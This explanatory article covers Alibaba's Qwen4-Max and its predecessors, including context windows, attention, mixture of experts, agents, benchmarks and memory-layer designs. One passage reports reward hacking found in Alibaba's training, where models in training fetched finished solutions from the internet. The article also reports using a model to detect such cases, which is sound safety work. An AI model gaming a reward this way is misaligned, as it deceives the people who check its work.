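# Qwen4-Max: Alibaba's flagship AI model, from its preview in November 2026

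## What Alibaba released, and the terms needed to follow it

Qwen4-Max is the flagship AI model of Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. It is a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next and writes by making such predictions repeatedly. Alibaba opened a preview on November 11, 2026 and made the model generally available on November 16 through its cloud service, QwenCloud (TechNode, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window*, 2026). The model takes in text, images and video and answers in text. Alibaba Cloud's *Model releases and updates* lists its purposes as coding, office work, designing web pages and other interfaces, and complex tasks for agents.

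### The Qwen family

Qwen (in Chinese, Tongyi Qianwen) is the name of both a series of models and the team inside Alibaba that builds them. The main commercial models come in three tiers, Max, Plus and Flash, which all accept the same kinds of input. Alibaba Cloud's *Text Generation and Visual Understanding* recommends Max when quality matters most, Plus for a balance of capability and cost, and Flash when cost matters most, but warns users to check that Flash's results are good enough. In an Alibaba Cloud price list from the time of the Qwen3.5 models, prices per million input tokens started at $0.359 for its Max model and $0.029 for Flash, about a twelfth as much.

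The number in a model's name marks its generation, and Alibaba does not move every tier to a new generation at the same time. When Qwen4-Max became the recommended Max model, the recommended Plus model was still Qwen3.7 and the recommended Flash model was Qwen3.8, so Qwen4-Max was the only Qwen4 model for its first weeks.

Alongside the commercial tiers, the team publishes smaller models that anyone can download, with their size in the name. The first from the new generation, Qwen4-35B-A3B, came out on December 4. It has 35 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts to store what the model learns, and uses about 3 billion of them for each token (the "A" stands for "activated"). It has the same architecture as Qwen4-Max, according to LLMBase's model directory, *Alibaba AI Models*.

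### Tokens and the context window

A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a word or part of a word. *Key Concepts*, the Qwen team's introduction to its models from the Qwen3 generation, gives the example of "tokenization", which the software splits into "token" and "ization". Those models had a vocabulary of about 151,600 such pieces, enough to spell out any text. Images and video become tokens too. Customers pay by the token, at a higher rate for tokens the model writes than for those it reads.

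The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including the instructions, any documents, the conversation so far and the text the model has itself produced. Qwen4-Max has a window of one million tokens. Qwen Cloud's *Text generation models* equates that to roughly 750,000 English words or ten novels, which assumes 75,000 words per novel. The Qwen team's rule of thumb for English is three to four characters per token, so a million tokens would hold 75,000 to 100,000 lines of code at 40 characters a line. A real project could fall well outside that range, because brackets, indentation and odd names don't split into tokens the way English prose does.

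The output limit is the most tokens a model may write in one reply, and it is usually far smaller than the context window. Qwen3.6-Plus, a model from April 2026, had a million-token window, enough for about ten novels, but could write only 64,000 tokens in an answer, which is less than one novel. A model with a large window may still miss details in the text it is given, so only tests can show how well it uses the window.

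### Attention, and why long inputs are expensive

Suppose line 9,000 of a program calls a function defined on line 12. To continue the program sensibly, a model has to connect the two lines. It does this through attention, the step in which it weighs earlier tokens while processing the current one.

Attention uses three lists of numbers that the model computes for every token: a query, a key and a value. The model compares the current token's query with the key of each token so far, including its own, by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The resulting score is high when the query and key match well. The model then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Each weight is proportional to exp(q · k / √d), where q is the query, k is the key and d is the length of those lists. Finally, the model multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the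 results. If training has gone well, the model gives the definition on line 12 a large weight and thousands of irrelevant lines almost none.

A model has dozens of layers, which process the text one after another. Each attention layer contains several heads, which do this weighing in parallel, each with its own queries and keys. One head may track grammar while another links names to their definitions.

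Full attention, the standard form, compares every token with every earlier one. Qwen models are causal, meaning that a token can draw on what came before it but not on what comes after. So the first token makes one comparison (with itself), the second makes two, and the last token of an input of N tokens makes N. The total is

1 + 2 + … + N = N(N + 1)/2.

For a million-token prompt, attention compares about 500 billion pairs of tokens for each head in each layer. A thousand-token prompt needs only about 500,000 comparisons, so making the input a thousand times longer requires about a million times as many. Most of the model's other work grows in proportion to the input's length, so attention is a small share of the computation in a short chat but can become the largest share in a very long document.

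Writing the answer also takes memory. The model produces one token at a time, and each new token needs the keys and values of everything before it. Because later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, those keys and values never change, so the model can store them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again. This saves a lot of arithmetic but uses memory, since every token adds an entry in every layer that uses full attention. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, at two bytes a number (round figures for illustration, not Qwen4-Max's own), one head in one layer stores 512 bytes per token, or about half a gigabyte for a million tokens. Heads can share entries to reduce this, but there are still dozens of layers, and every user with a long document needs a separate cache. The hardware also has to read through that cache again for each token of the answer.

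Developers now compete on this figure. Alibaba also sells DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Alibaba Cloud advertises that the model's cache needs a quarter of the fast chip memory and an eighth of the disk storage of the previous generation, and that long inputs therefore cost much less. Qwen4-Max does not use full attention, in order to reduce both the number of comparisons and the size of the cache. Some of its layers read only selected blocks of the input, and the rest compress earlier input into a memory of fixed size.

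### Mixture of experts

The other large saving comes from using only some of the parameters for each token. Qwen4-Max is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts, whereas a dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to those with the highest scores, so the next token may go to quite different ones. The name "expert" is slightly misleading, because training forms these sub-networks without anyone assigning them subjects, and there need not be one for law or chemistry.

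Deutscher (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* that Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters in its main body, of which 71 billion, or about 3%, are active for any one token. A common rule of thumb is two operations per active parameter, so processing a token takes around 1.4 × 10^11 operations, compared with 4.8 × 10^12 for a dense model of the same size. Another 328 billion parameters, not included in the 2.4 trillion, serve as a lookup table for short sequences of tokens.

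This saving doesn't apply to memory. A server handles many users' tokens at once, and together they use most of the experts, so all 2.4 trillion parameters have to stay in memory. At one byte each, they take up 2.4 terabytes, far more than any single graphics chip can hold. The total parameter count therefore determines what hardware can hold the model, while the computation needed for each token depends largely on the active count.

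Attention adds to the computation that the active parameters require. Consider a hypothetical model with 71 billion active parameters and 60 layers of full attention, each with 64 heads that use lists of 128 numbers. Each comparison takes about 512 operations, counting the score and the weighted sum. For the millionth token, attention alone would take about 2 × 10^12 operations, some fourteen times what the active parameters require. A mixture of experts makes a model of this size practical on short inputs, but with a million-token window the savings would be lost without a form of attention that needs less computation.

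### Thinking mode and agents

In thinking mode, a model writes out reasoning before its answer. Qwen Cloud recommends this mode for multi-step mathematics, debugging, planning the structure of software and cross-checking legal texts. On many Qwen models, developers can switch it on or off with each request; LLMBase lists it as on by default for Qwen4-Max. The reasoning consists of output tokens, so it takes time and costs money even if the user never reads it. A 500-token reply after 10,000 tokens of reasoning costs as much as 10,500 tokens of output without reasoning. A model with a low price per token can therefore still be expensive if it needs many tokens to finish a job.

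An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal, a browser or a spreadsheet. The model itself only writes text. The developer supplies a description of each tool, and to use one, the model writes a request in a fixed format with the tool's name and inputs. Software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation. The model reads the result and decides on the next step. This cycle repeats until the model stops or someone stops it.

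These loops can get long. In one of Alibaba's demonstrations, Qwen4-Max made 454 tool calls while searching for molecules that might act on a target in Alzheimer's disease, according to 凤凰网's *阿里发布Qwen4-Max* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch. If each call and its result took up 2,000 tokens (an assumption, since the report gives no count), the record would reach about 900,000 tokens, close to the whole window. A long window lets an agent work for longer before it has to save space by summarising or dropping old results, which risks losing something it needs later.

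The loop also sends the model the same text repeatedly, because each step's input includes the full record of earlier steps. Providers can keep the key-value cache between steps and process only the new text. They charge less for cached input, and for a long-running agent this cached rate may matter more than the list price.

### Weights and benchmark scores

In practice, "weights" and "parameters" mean the same thing. A model has open weights if its developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. People outside the company can then keep the model on their own machines, study its internal workings, retrain it for a special purpose or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. News reports often call such models "open source", but the term is imprecise because the training data and training code may well stay private.

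Qwen4-Max is closed, so customers can use it only through Alibaba's services. Among earlier Max models, only its direct predecessor, Qwen3.8-Max, had open weights, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a Korean developers' forum post that examines Alibaba's launch post in detail. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) therefore overstates the change when it contrasts Qwen4-Max with "earlier Qwen flagships" in the plural.

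A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks marked in a fixed way, and the score is usually the share a model gets right. According to Alibaba Cloud's release log, Kimi-K3.1-Pro, a rival from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, meaning it completed about two thirds of the coding challenges in the set. Small gaps between models deserve little weight. On a test of 100 tasks, a model that solves half has a standard error of about five points, so a lead of two or three points could easily be luck.

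A model's score can also vary considerably with how long it may think, which tools it has and how many attempts count. If the tasks or their solutions were in the training data, the score partly measures memory. Benchmarks also differ in who chooses the tasks and runs the test. Several of Alibaba's main claims about Qwen4-Max rest on Work360, the Qwen team's own benchmark of professional work in 721 fields. The Intelligence Index comes from an outside testing firm, Artificial Analysis, which runs many benchmarks on models from different companies and combines the results into one number. That makes models easier to rank, though two with the same total can be good at very different things.

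## September 2025 to September 2026: the Max models that came before

In September 2025, Alibaba's flagship model accepted only text, up to about 262,000 tokens. By August 2026, the flagship accepted up to a million tokens of text, images and video, and anyone could download a reduced version of it. The three main releases over that year were Qwen3-Max, Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.8-Max. The Max name is older. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen LLMs* (2025) lists versions from April 2024, including one with a context window of only 8,000 tokens.

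### Qwen3-Max, September 2025

Qwen3-Max has more than a trillion parameters, and Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens. It is a mixture-of-experts model with the same general design as the smaller Qwen3 models, so the main change was size. The full title of Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Max* ends with "Just Scale it". The model accepted only text, and Alibaba did not release its weights.

Alibaba reported that Qwen3-Max scored 69.6% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and 74.8% on Tau2-Bench, a test of using tools. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that an early version had reached third place on Text Arena, a public ranking in which people choose between two anonymous answers. But on Artificial Analysis's index, Qwen3-Max ranked just below Qwen3-235B-A22B, a model from the same family with less than a quarter of the parameters.

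Alibaba also made training more efficient. Training used 30% more of the chips' theoretical computing speed than it had for Qwen2.5-Max, the previous flagship, and lost only a fifth as much time to hardware failures. A new method for training on very long texts is the part relevant to the history of the million-token window.

### ChunkFlow, and training on a million tokens

Training on a long text takes much more memory than reading one. After running the text forward through the model, the software works backward through the layers to calculate how each parameter should change. This requires the intermediate results of the forward pass (the activations) for every token in every layer, and with a very long text, these no longer fit on one chip. A common solution is context parallelism, which cuts the text into pieces and puts each on a different chip.

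This is wasteful if most of the training texts are short. In *Efficient Long Context Fine-tuning with Chunk Flow*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined a public collection of chatbot conversations. More than 99% were shorter than 4,000 tokens, while the longest had about 303,000. To train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on texts of up to 256,000 tokens, the team needed 16 chips instead of 4. Using 16 chips cut training speed by about 65% for texts under 32,000 tokens.

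ChunkFlow, the team's alternative, divides the training material into chunks of roughly equal size. It packs short texts together and cuts up long ones. A chunk of complete short texts needs no special treatment, but the chunks of a long text depend on one another, because each token draws on the keys and values of earlier tokens. ChunkFlow handles them like this:

1. It runs the chunks forward in order. It keeps the keys and values of every chunk, but deletes the other activations of all except the last few.
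2. It runs the backward pass from the last chunk to the first, since the calculation for an early chunk depends on how later chunks used its keys and values.
3. When it reaches a chunk whose activations it has deleted, it runs that chunk forward again to recreate them, then continues backward.
4. It adds up the parameter changes from all the chunks, which gives the same result as processing the text in one piece.

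If a text has N chunks and the software keeps the activations of K of them at a time, N − K chunks go through the forward pass twice. Peak memory depends mostly on K times the chunk size and hardly on the length of the text. For example, a text of 256,000 tokens might be split into 32 chunks, with K = 1. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, as the team assumes, processing this text normally takes 32 + 64 = 96 units of time, and ChunkFlow adds 31, or about a third. Such long texts are rare, and short ones no longer need a hardware layout designed for the longest.

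With chunks of 2,000 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model needed 41.6 GiB of memory per chip for texts of up to 32,000 tokens and 45.6 GiB for texts of up to 256,000. The extra 4 GiB held keys and values, which grow with the text. At that rate, a text of a million tokens would need roughly 17 GiB more than one of 32,000, which is manageable for a small model. ChunkFlow trained models up to 4.53 times as fast as Megatron-LM, the widely used training software it builds on.

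These experiments stopped at 256,000 tokens and 72 billion parameters. For Qwen3-Max, Alibaba Cloud reported three times the throughput of context parallelism and credited ChunkFlow with making training on million-token texts possible. It did not publish the text lengths or the number of chips used. The threefold figure is plausible given the smaller experiments, but nobody outside the company can check it. ChunkFlow does not change the number of attention comparisons, so it did not make long texts cheaper for customers to use.

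### What Qwen3-Max's users could send

Qwen3-Max customers never got the million-token window. In October 2025 Alibaba Cloud listed the model with a context window of 262,144 tokens, about two and a half novels. A request could contain up to 258,048 tokens and a reply up to 65,536. The cheaper Plus and Flash models already had million-token windows. Alibaba Cloud's *Model list* (2026) still shows a 262,144-token window for Qwen3-Max in April 2026.

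Alibaba may have capped the length of requests to its trillion-parameter model because long ones probably cost more per token to process. That would explain its prices, which rose with request length. International customers paid $1.20 per million input tokens for requests of up to 32,000 tokens, $2.40 for up to 128,000, and $3 above that. Output prices rose in the same proportion, from $6 to $15.

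Qwen3-Max also lacked a thinking mode at first. Alibaba was training a separate reasoning version, and Tongyi Lab's *The Tongyi Weekly* (2025) announced an early preview of it in November.

### Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026

After a Qwen3.6-Max preview in April, Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max in May 2026. It kept the weights closed and did not disclose the number of parameters. The launch version accepted only text. On June 8 Alibaba added a version that also accepted images and video, but customers who requested "qwen3.7-max" still got the text-only model.

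This model did have a million-token window. Alibaba Cloud set the maximum input at 991,808 tokens, or 983,616 in thinking mode. The answer had to fit in the same window, so an input of the maximum length left room for only about 8,000 tokens of output, or 16,000 in thinking mode. Alibaba limited output to 65,536 tokens at launch and later doubled that limit. The price no longer depended on the length of the request.

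Alibaba designed Qwen3.7-Max mainly for work as an agent. It trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.7* describes a training system with three interchangeable parts: the task, the harness (the software that gives the model its tools and runs its requests) and the verifier that checks the result. The same task could appear in several harnesses with different verifiers, so a trick that worked in only one combination would earn little reward.

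In its best-known demonstration, Qwen3.7-Max spent 35 hours speeding up a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. The kernel was part of SGLang, a popular program for running language models, and calculated attention between new tokens and a cache of up to 32,000 earlier ones. The chip came from T-Head, Alibaba's semiconductor company, and its design had not appeared in the model's training. Qwen3.7-Max had the existing code, a description of the task and a script for testing results, but no documentation for the chip. It made 1,158 tool calls and tested candidate kernels 432 times. It was still finding improvements after 30 hours, and its final code ran ten times as fast as the original on average.

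Alibaba gave the same task to other models. GLM 5.1 achieved a 7.3-fold speedup, Kimi K2.6 fivefold, DeepSeek V4 Pro 3.3-fold and Alibaba's own Qwen3.6-Plus 1.1-fold. Alibaba chose the task and the chip and ran the comparison itself. The original code may also have been a poor fit for such an unusual chip, which would have left room for large gains, and GLM's result suggests this. On KernelBench L3, a standard set of 50 kernel problems, Qwen3.7-Max beat the usual automatic optimizer on 96%, one problem fewer than Claude Opus 4.6 at 98%. The 35-hour run is therefore decent evidence that the model could keep a long job going, but much weaker evidence that it wrote better kernels than its rivals.

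Alibaba also used Qwen3.7-Max to look for reward hacking, where a model in training earns its reward by a trick instead of doing the task. According to The Decoder's *Alibaba's latest AI model ran autonomously for 35 hours to optimize code*, Qwen3.7-Max examined 13,952 training attempts on software tasks over 86 hours, wrote 13 new detection rules and flagged 1,618 cases. In some attempts, the model being trained had fetched the finished solution from the internet. The number of flagged cases shows that the problem was common in Alibaba's training, but it doesn't include any cases the monitor missed.

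In tests by Artificial Analysis, Qwen3.7-Max scored 56.6 on the Intelligence Index, the best result for a Chinese model at the time, according to the newsletter article *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. It also had the lowest rate of false answers among the leading models on a test of factual knowledge, partly because it declined to answer more than half the questions.

### Qwen3.8-Max, August 2026

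Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max in mid-July and launched it on August 3. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active for each token, and takes text, images and video. Its context window is a million tokens. A reply can have up to 131,072 tokens (usually rounded to 128,000 or 131,000), plus up to 262,144 tokens of reasoning.

The design came from Qwen3.5, a smaller model that Alibaba had released in February with open weights. Qwen's description of the downloadable version lists 92 layers. Three out of every four are Gated DeltaNet layers, which have a memory of fixed size. The other 23 use ordinary attention and need a key-value cache. For each token, each of these layers stores a key and a value for 4 heads, and each key or value contains 256 numbers. At two bytes per number, that comes to about 94 kilobytes per token, or 94 gigabytes for a million tokens. If all 92 layers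 used attention, a million tokens would need 377 gigabytes. Even 94 gigabytes for one user's document is more than many AI chips can hold, and the 23 attention layers still compare every token with every earlier one. Alibaba redesigned those layers in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next before bringing the new design to Qwen4-Max.

#### Scores against rivals

Alibaba published results on 31 benchmarks alongside those of three American models and Qwen3.7-Max. The selection below includes both weak and strong results. All figures are percentages or scores out of 100.

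| Benchmark | Subject | Qwen3.7-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tasks in a terminal | 74.5 | 86.6 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Changes to real software | 60.6 | 67.7 | 69.2 | 80.0 | 64.6 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Software engineering | 21.6 | 56.6 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| PaperBench | Reproducing research papers | 64.8 | 93.0 | 80.3 | 88.8 | 90.5 |
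| CoWorkBench | Alibaba's own test of professional work | 64.6 | 74.8 | 72.3 | 75.9 | 71.5 |
| HLE, without tools | Difficult expert questions | 41.4 | 43.6 | 45.7 | 53.3 | 47.2 |
| MRCR v2, 256K | Finding details in long texts | 86.7 | 92.9 | 83.2 | – | 93.8 |

Qwen3.8-Max beat its predecessor on all 31 tests and more than doubled its score on DeepSWE. It came first against the American models on six tests and tied on one, mostly in law, finance, health and following instructions. It led on only one of the twelve coding tests, PaperBench. The long-text test went up to about 256,000 tokens, only a quarter of the model's context window.

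Alibaba also didn't compare the models under equal conditions. On Terminal-Bench, it ran its own model and used the best published scores for the others. On WideSearch, a test of web research, it used one harness for its own models and another for its rivals' models. It also corrected faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro and tested every model on the corrected set, which is fair, but those scores can't be compared with scores from the original benchmark.

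When Qwen3.8-Max came out, Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's claim that it narrowly beat Kimi K3, a Chinese rival released in July, on key benchmarks. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 higher, with a score of 60 to Qwen3.8-Max's 58. Qwen3.8-Max still placed fifth overall, one point above Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Qwen3.7-Max scored 47 in the same ranking, so the improvement was 11 points. Its earlier score of 56.6 came from a different version of the index, with ten tests instead of nine, so comparing it with 58 would greatly understate the improvement.

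The improvement came with a higher cost per task. Alibaba had cut the price from $2.50 to $2 per million input tokens and from $7.50 to $6 per million output tokens, but the new model wrote so many more tokens that the average cost of a task on the index rose from $0.54 to $1.13. Kimi K3 scored higher and cost $0.86 per task.

Qwen3.8-Max did best on tasks that required tools. On August 6, 2026, it ranked first on Artificial Analysis's Agentic Index with 55.4 points, ahead of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, according to Wallstreetcn's *Artificial Analysis榜单*. The previous best score by a Chinese model was Kimi K3's 50.1. Qwen3.8-Max also came first on a test of handling bank customers' requests, completing 51.3% of them.

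#### Jobs that lasted for days

Alibaba's demonstrations were longer than before. In the first, Qwen3.8-Max spent about 16 days building oh-my-cli, a program for running coding agents from a terminal. It turned users' requests into numbered issues on GitHub, a site for sharing code, then assigned them to itself, wrote the code and ran the tests. Changes that passed went into the project automatically. By July 30 it had made 265 commits (saved sets of changes), 127 pull requests (proposals to merge changes) and 151 issues without human help, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks*. These counts measure activity rather than quality, but the project is public, so others can judge the code.

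For the second, the model received a research paper and a set of graphics chips, but no code. The paper, *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning*, describes a method for choosing the most useful training examples, which favours those with many points where a model is unsure how to continue. According to Tabbit's *Qwen3.8 Max* (2026), a translation of Alibaba's launch post, the model spent about 37 of the 125 hours writing the training and testing programs and reproducing the paper's six main results. It spent the remaining 88 trying 18 ideas of its own over four rounds. In all, it wrote about 7,600 lines of code and ran 33 training jobs.

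The best of those ideas beat the paper's method by 2.7 points on AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. This is less impressive than the reproduction. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, and the best of 18 attempts on such a small test will often look better than it is. If the model also used AIME24 to choose between its ideas, part of the gain is probably luck. Reproducing six results from a paper without any starting code doesn't have that weakness and would take a human engineer several days.

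Alibaba was less careful with a third example, a competition to work out what online shoppers wanted based on their messages and screenshots. In its launch announcement, Alibaba (2026) wrote that the model "outperformed human participants", but 68 of the 526 human teams did at least as well. The model was ahead of the other 458 within 24 hours, after 45 submissions.

In a chip-design task, the model also reduced an encryption circuit from 8,298 logic gates to 678 over about 500 steps. A single change at step 22 removed 6,288 gates by replacing a large divider. The later steps removed gates more slowly but still cut two thirds of what remained.

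Alibaba credits this endurance to a wider range of training tasks, including some that took several days and others that involved large, messy folders of files. The model's score on Alibaba's internal measure rose from 0.474 to 0.725 as the company added training environments, and peaked at around 4,000 environments before slipping slightly.

### The first Max weights anyone could download

On August 12 Qwen published the weights as Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Until then Alibaba had released the weights of smaller models and a few large ones, but kept every Max model closed. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* had attributed that policy to a wish to earn money from the best models. Moonshot AI had just shown with Kimi K3 that a Chinese company could give away a model of similar quality. This may have influenced Alibaba, though it had already promised the weights when it launched the model.

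The downloadable model differed from the one Alibaba sold. It handled only text, users could not turn off thinking, and its default context window was 262,144 tokens. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists the lack of a million-token window among the download's limits, although Qwen states that users can extend the window to 1,010,000 tokens. Few organizations have the hardware to run a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, even without the longer window.

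The licence also required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to credit Qwen. Companies that earned more than $50 million a year from coding assistants built on the model, or from selling access to it, needed a separate licence. Most users would never reach those limits, but a large cloud provider competing with Alibaba could.

### The September 2 update

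Three weeks after publishing the weights, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max-0902, named after its date. It was the same 2.4-trillion-parameter model with further training for coding and office work. Van Weelie (2026) writes in *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-Max-0902 for coding, agents and vision* that the update was also meant to handle longer agent tasks and understand images better. The million-token context window and the price did not change.

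TechNode reported that the update gained 22 points on a ranking of web-page design and took first place with 1,691. The ranking is based on people's votes between pairs of results. On the usual rating scale, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of direct comparisons, so most users would struggle to notice the difference. Claude Opus 5 scored 1,686 in August, which makes the two practically equal.

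The September update matters mostly because Alibaba later used it as the baseline for reporting Qwen4-Max's improvements. It was somewhat better at coding than the August version. Alibaba did not publish the September weights, according to LLM Reference's *Qwen3.8-Max-0902*, and it kept Qwen4-Max closed too, so anyone who wants to check the comparisons has to run both models on Alibaba's own service.

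## August 2026: the attention design that makes a million tokens affordable

On August 26, 2026, a week before the last update to Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Although it carries the Qwen3.8 name, the model has the architecture that Alibaba later used for Qwen4. It has 125 billion parameters, of which 6 billion are active for each token, plus a separate lookup table with another 51 billion. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), a technical post from the organization behind SGLang, compares it to Qwen3-Next, an earlier model that the Qwen team used to test the design of Qwen3.5.

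Alibaba has published few details of Qwen4-Max's internals, so Flash-Next is the best guide to how the flagship handles a million tokens. Anyone can download it and inspect its layers, and the Qwen team has described the experiments behind its design. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the base version of Flash-Next (the model before its training as an assistant) with that of Qwen3.7-Plus, which has 397 billion parameters. Flash-Next scored higher on eight of fourteen benchmarks and at most 2.6 points lower on the others. Training it took about a ninth of the computation, because it had a third as many active parameters and learned from a third as many tokens. The comparison covers all the design changes at once, including the lookup table and a wider path between layers, so it can't show how much the new attention contributed.

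### The licence

Alibaba released Flash-Next under its own Qwen community licence, version 1.0, rather than Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows almost any use, so companies need to check the terms before building a product on the model.

The choice of licence also affects Alibaba's duties under the European Union's AI Act. The Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from keeping technical documentation ready for regulators and from giving information to companies that build on the model. The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone use, change and pass on the model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that restrict use above a certain number of users or require a separate commercial licence for some purposes. The licence for the Qwen3.8-Max weights, which has separate terms for large coding and hosting businesses, would not qualify.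 Constantin (2026), in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*, reported that Flash-Next's licence may not qualify either. Without the exemption, Europeans could still download the model, but Alibaba would have both duties. Alibaba must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data in either case.

### Three memory layers for every attention layer

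Flash-Next has 48 layers, arranged in 12 units of four. Each unit has three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one layer of Qwen Sparse Attention. Qwen4-Max repeats the same unit, according to PyTorchKR. Qwen3.8-Max had the same pattern, but with full attention in every fourth layer.

A Gated DeltaNet layer's memory has a fixed size, so processing the millionth token takes no more work than processing the tenth. But this memory loses detail, and an exact variable name from 800,000 tokens ago may no longer be recoverable from it. The attention layer in each unit can still access that passage because it keeps the original keys and values.

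To choose between designs, Qiu and colleagues trained three versions of a 25-billion-parameter model on 480 billion tokens each. The version with full attention in every layer averaged 49.9% on nine benchmarks. The second version averaged 51.2% and used sliding-window attention in three of every four layers, where each token can draw only on the most recent 128 tokens. The third used Gated DeltaNet in those layers instead. It averaged 53.8% and beat full attention on eight of the nine benchmarks. At this size, the layers that need less computation did better than the full-attention layers they replaced. However, the benchmarks covered subjects such as school mathematics, general knowledge and short programs, and none required a long memory.

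### How Gated DeltaNet updates its memory

Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, introduced the layer. As in ordinary attention, the model computes a query q, a key k and a value v for each token. It doesn't store them. It uses the key and value to change the memory, a table S, and then uses the query to read from it:

S_t = α_t S_{t−1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

o_t = S_t q_t

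Here t is the position of the current token, S_{t−1} and S_t are the memory before and after that token, and o_t is what the layer reads out. The matrix I is the identity, which leaves anything it multiplies unchanged. The term k_t k_tᵀ picks out whatever the memory holds under the current key, and v_t k_tᵀ stores the new value under that key.

The other two symbols are numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes for each token. The first, α_t, sets how much of the whole memory the model keeps. A value near 0 erases almost all of it, which is useful when one document ends and an unrelated one begins. The second, β_t, sets how strongly the new value replaces the old one under the same key. A value near 0 barely changes the old entry.

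Suppose, as a toy example, that the memory holds two settings from a program. Each value is a single number and each key has two numbers. "Timeout" has the key (1, 0) and the value 10, and "retries" has the key (0, 1) and the value 4, so the memory is [10, 4]. The program now sets the timeout to 30. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.5, the update goes like this:

1. The layer shrinks the whole memory to 90%, which gives [9, 3.6].
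2. It reads the value now under the key (1, 0), which is 9.
3. It subtracts this from the new value: 30 − 9 = 21.
4. It adds half of that difference under the same key, which gives [19.5, 3.6].

A query of (1, 0) now returns 19.5, partway between the old timeout and the new one. If α and β had both been 1, the memory would have become [30, 4], with the timeout replaced and the retries unchanged. Linear attention, the simplest earlier method of this kind, only adds to the memory, so it would have given [40, 4], with a timeout of 40 that the program never had.

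The same example shows how such a memory fails. Two-number keys can point in only two directions at right angles to each other, and "timeout" and "retries" have taken both. Suppose the program adds a third setting with the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value 8. With α and β still at 1, the memory changes from [30, 4] to [22.08, −6.56]. The new setting reads back correctly as 8, but the timeout now reads back as 22.08 instead of 30, and the retries as −6.56 instead of 4. Yang and colleagues call these "memory collisions". Real keys are longer, with 128 numbers in one of Qwen's smaller models, but each head there can still keep at most 128 values fully separate. A novel or a large code project contains far more than 128 things worth remembering.

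Yang and colleagues tested how often models with 1.3 billion parameters could retrieve a long random identifier hidden in a text. Gated DeltaNet succeeded 86.6% of the time in texts of about 1,000 tokens but only 27.6% at 4,000. At that length, Mamba2, an older design that fades the whole memory without replacing single entries, fell to 4.6%, and DeltaNet, which replaces entries but cannot fade the rest, fell to 22.4%. Combining the two mechanisms helps, but not nearly enough for a program that must recall one line exactly. Larger models have more memory, but it still doesn't grow with the text, which is a good reason to keep some attention layers.

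Each memory in such a layer depends on the one before it, so training token by token would be slow. Yang and colleagues sped this up by cutting the text into chunks. The software processes all the tokens in a chunk together, using large matrix multiplications that AI chips do quickly, and passes only the memory on to the next chunk. Qwen's own version of this software runs the forward pass two to three times as fast as the widely used one, and the backward pass about twice as fast.

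### How Qwen Sparse Attention chooses what to read

Since most earlier tokens get almost no weight in full attention, Qwen Sparse Attention first makes a cheap estimate of where the important ones are. It then runs ordinary attention on those alone. For each token, Flash-Next's attention layers do the following:

1. A small component called the indexer gives the token a short index key of 128 numbers, separate from the key that attention uses. Once four consecutive tokens have index keys, the indexer averages them into a single key for that block of four.
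2. The indexer also computes four index queries for the current token and scores every complete block against them. With q_h for the queries and k_b for the key of block b, the score is max(0, q_1 · k_b) + max(0, q_2 · k_b) + max(0, q_3 · k_b) + max(0, q_4 · k_b).
3. The layer keeps the 512 blocks with the highest scores, which contain 2,048 tokens.
4. It adds the latest tokens that do not yet fill a block, of which there are at most three.
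5. It runs ordinary attention on these tokens, 2,051 at most.

The averaging affects only the choice of blocks. In the last step, the layer uses the original key and value of each selected token, so the four tokens in a block remain distinct.

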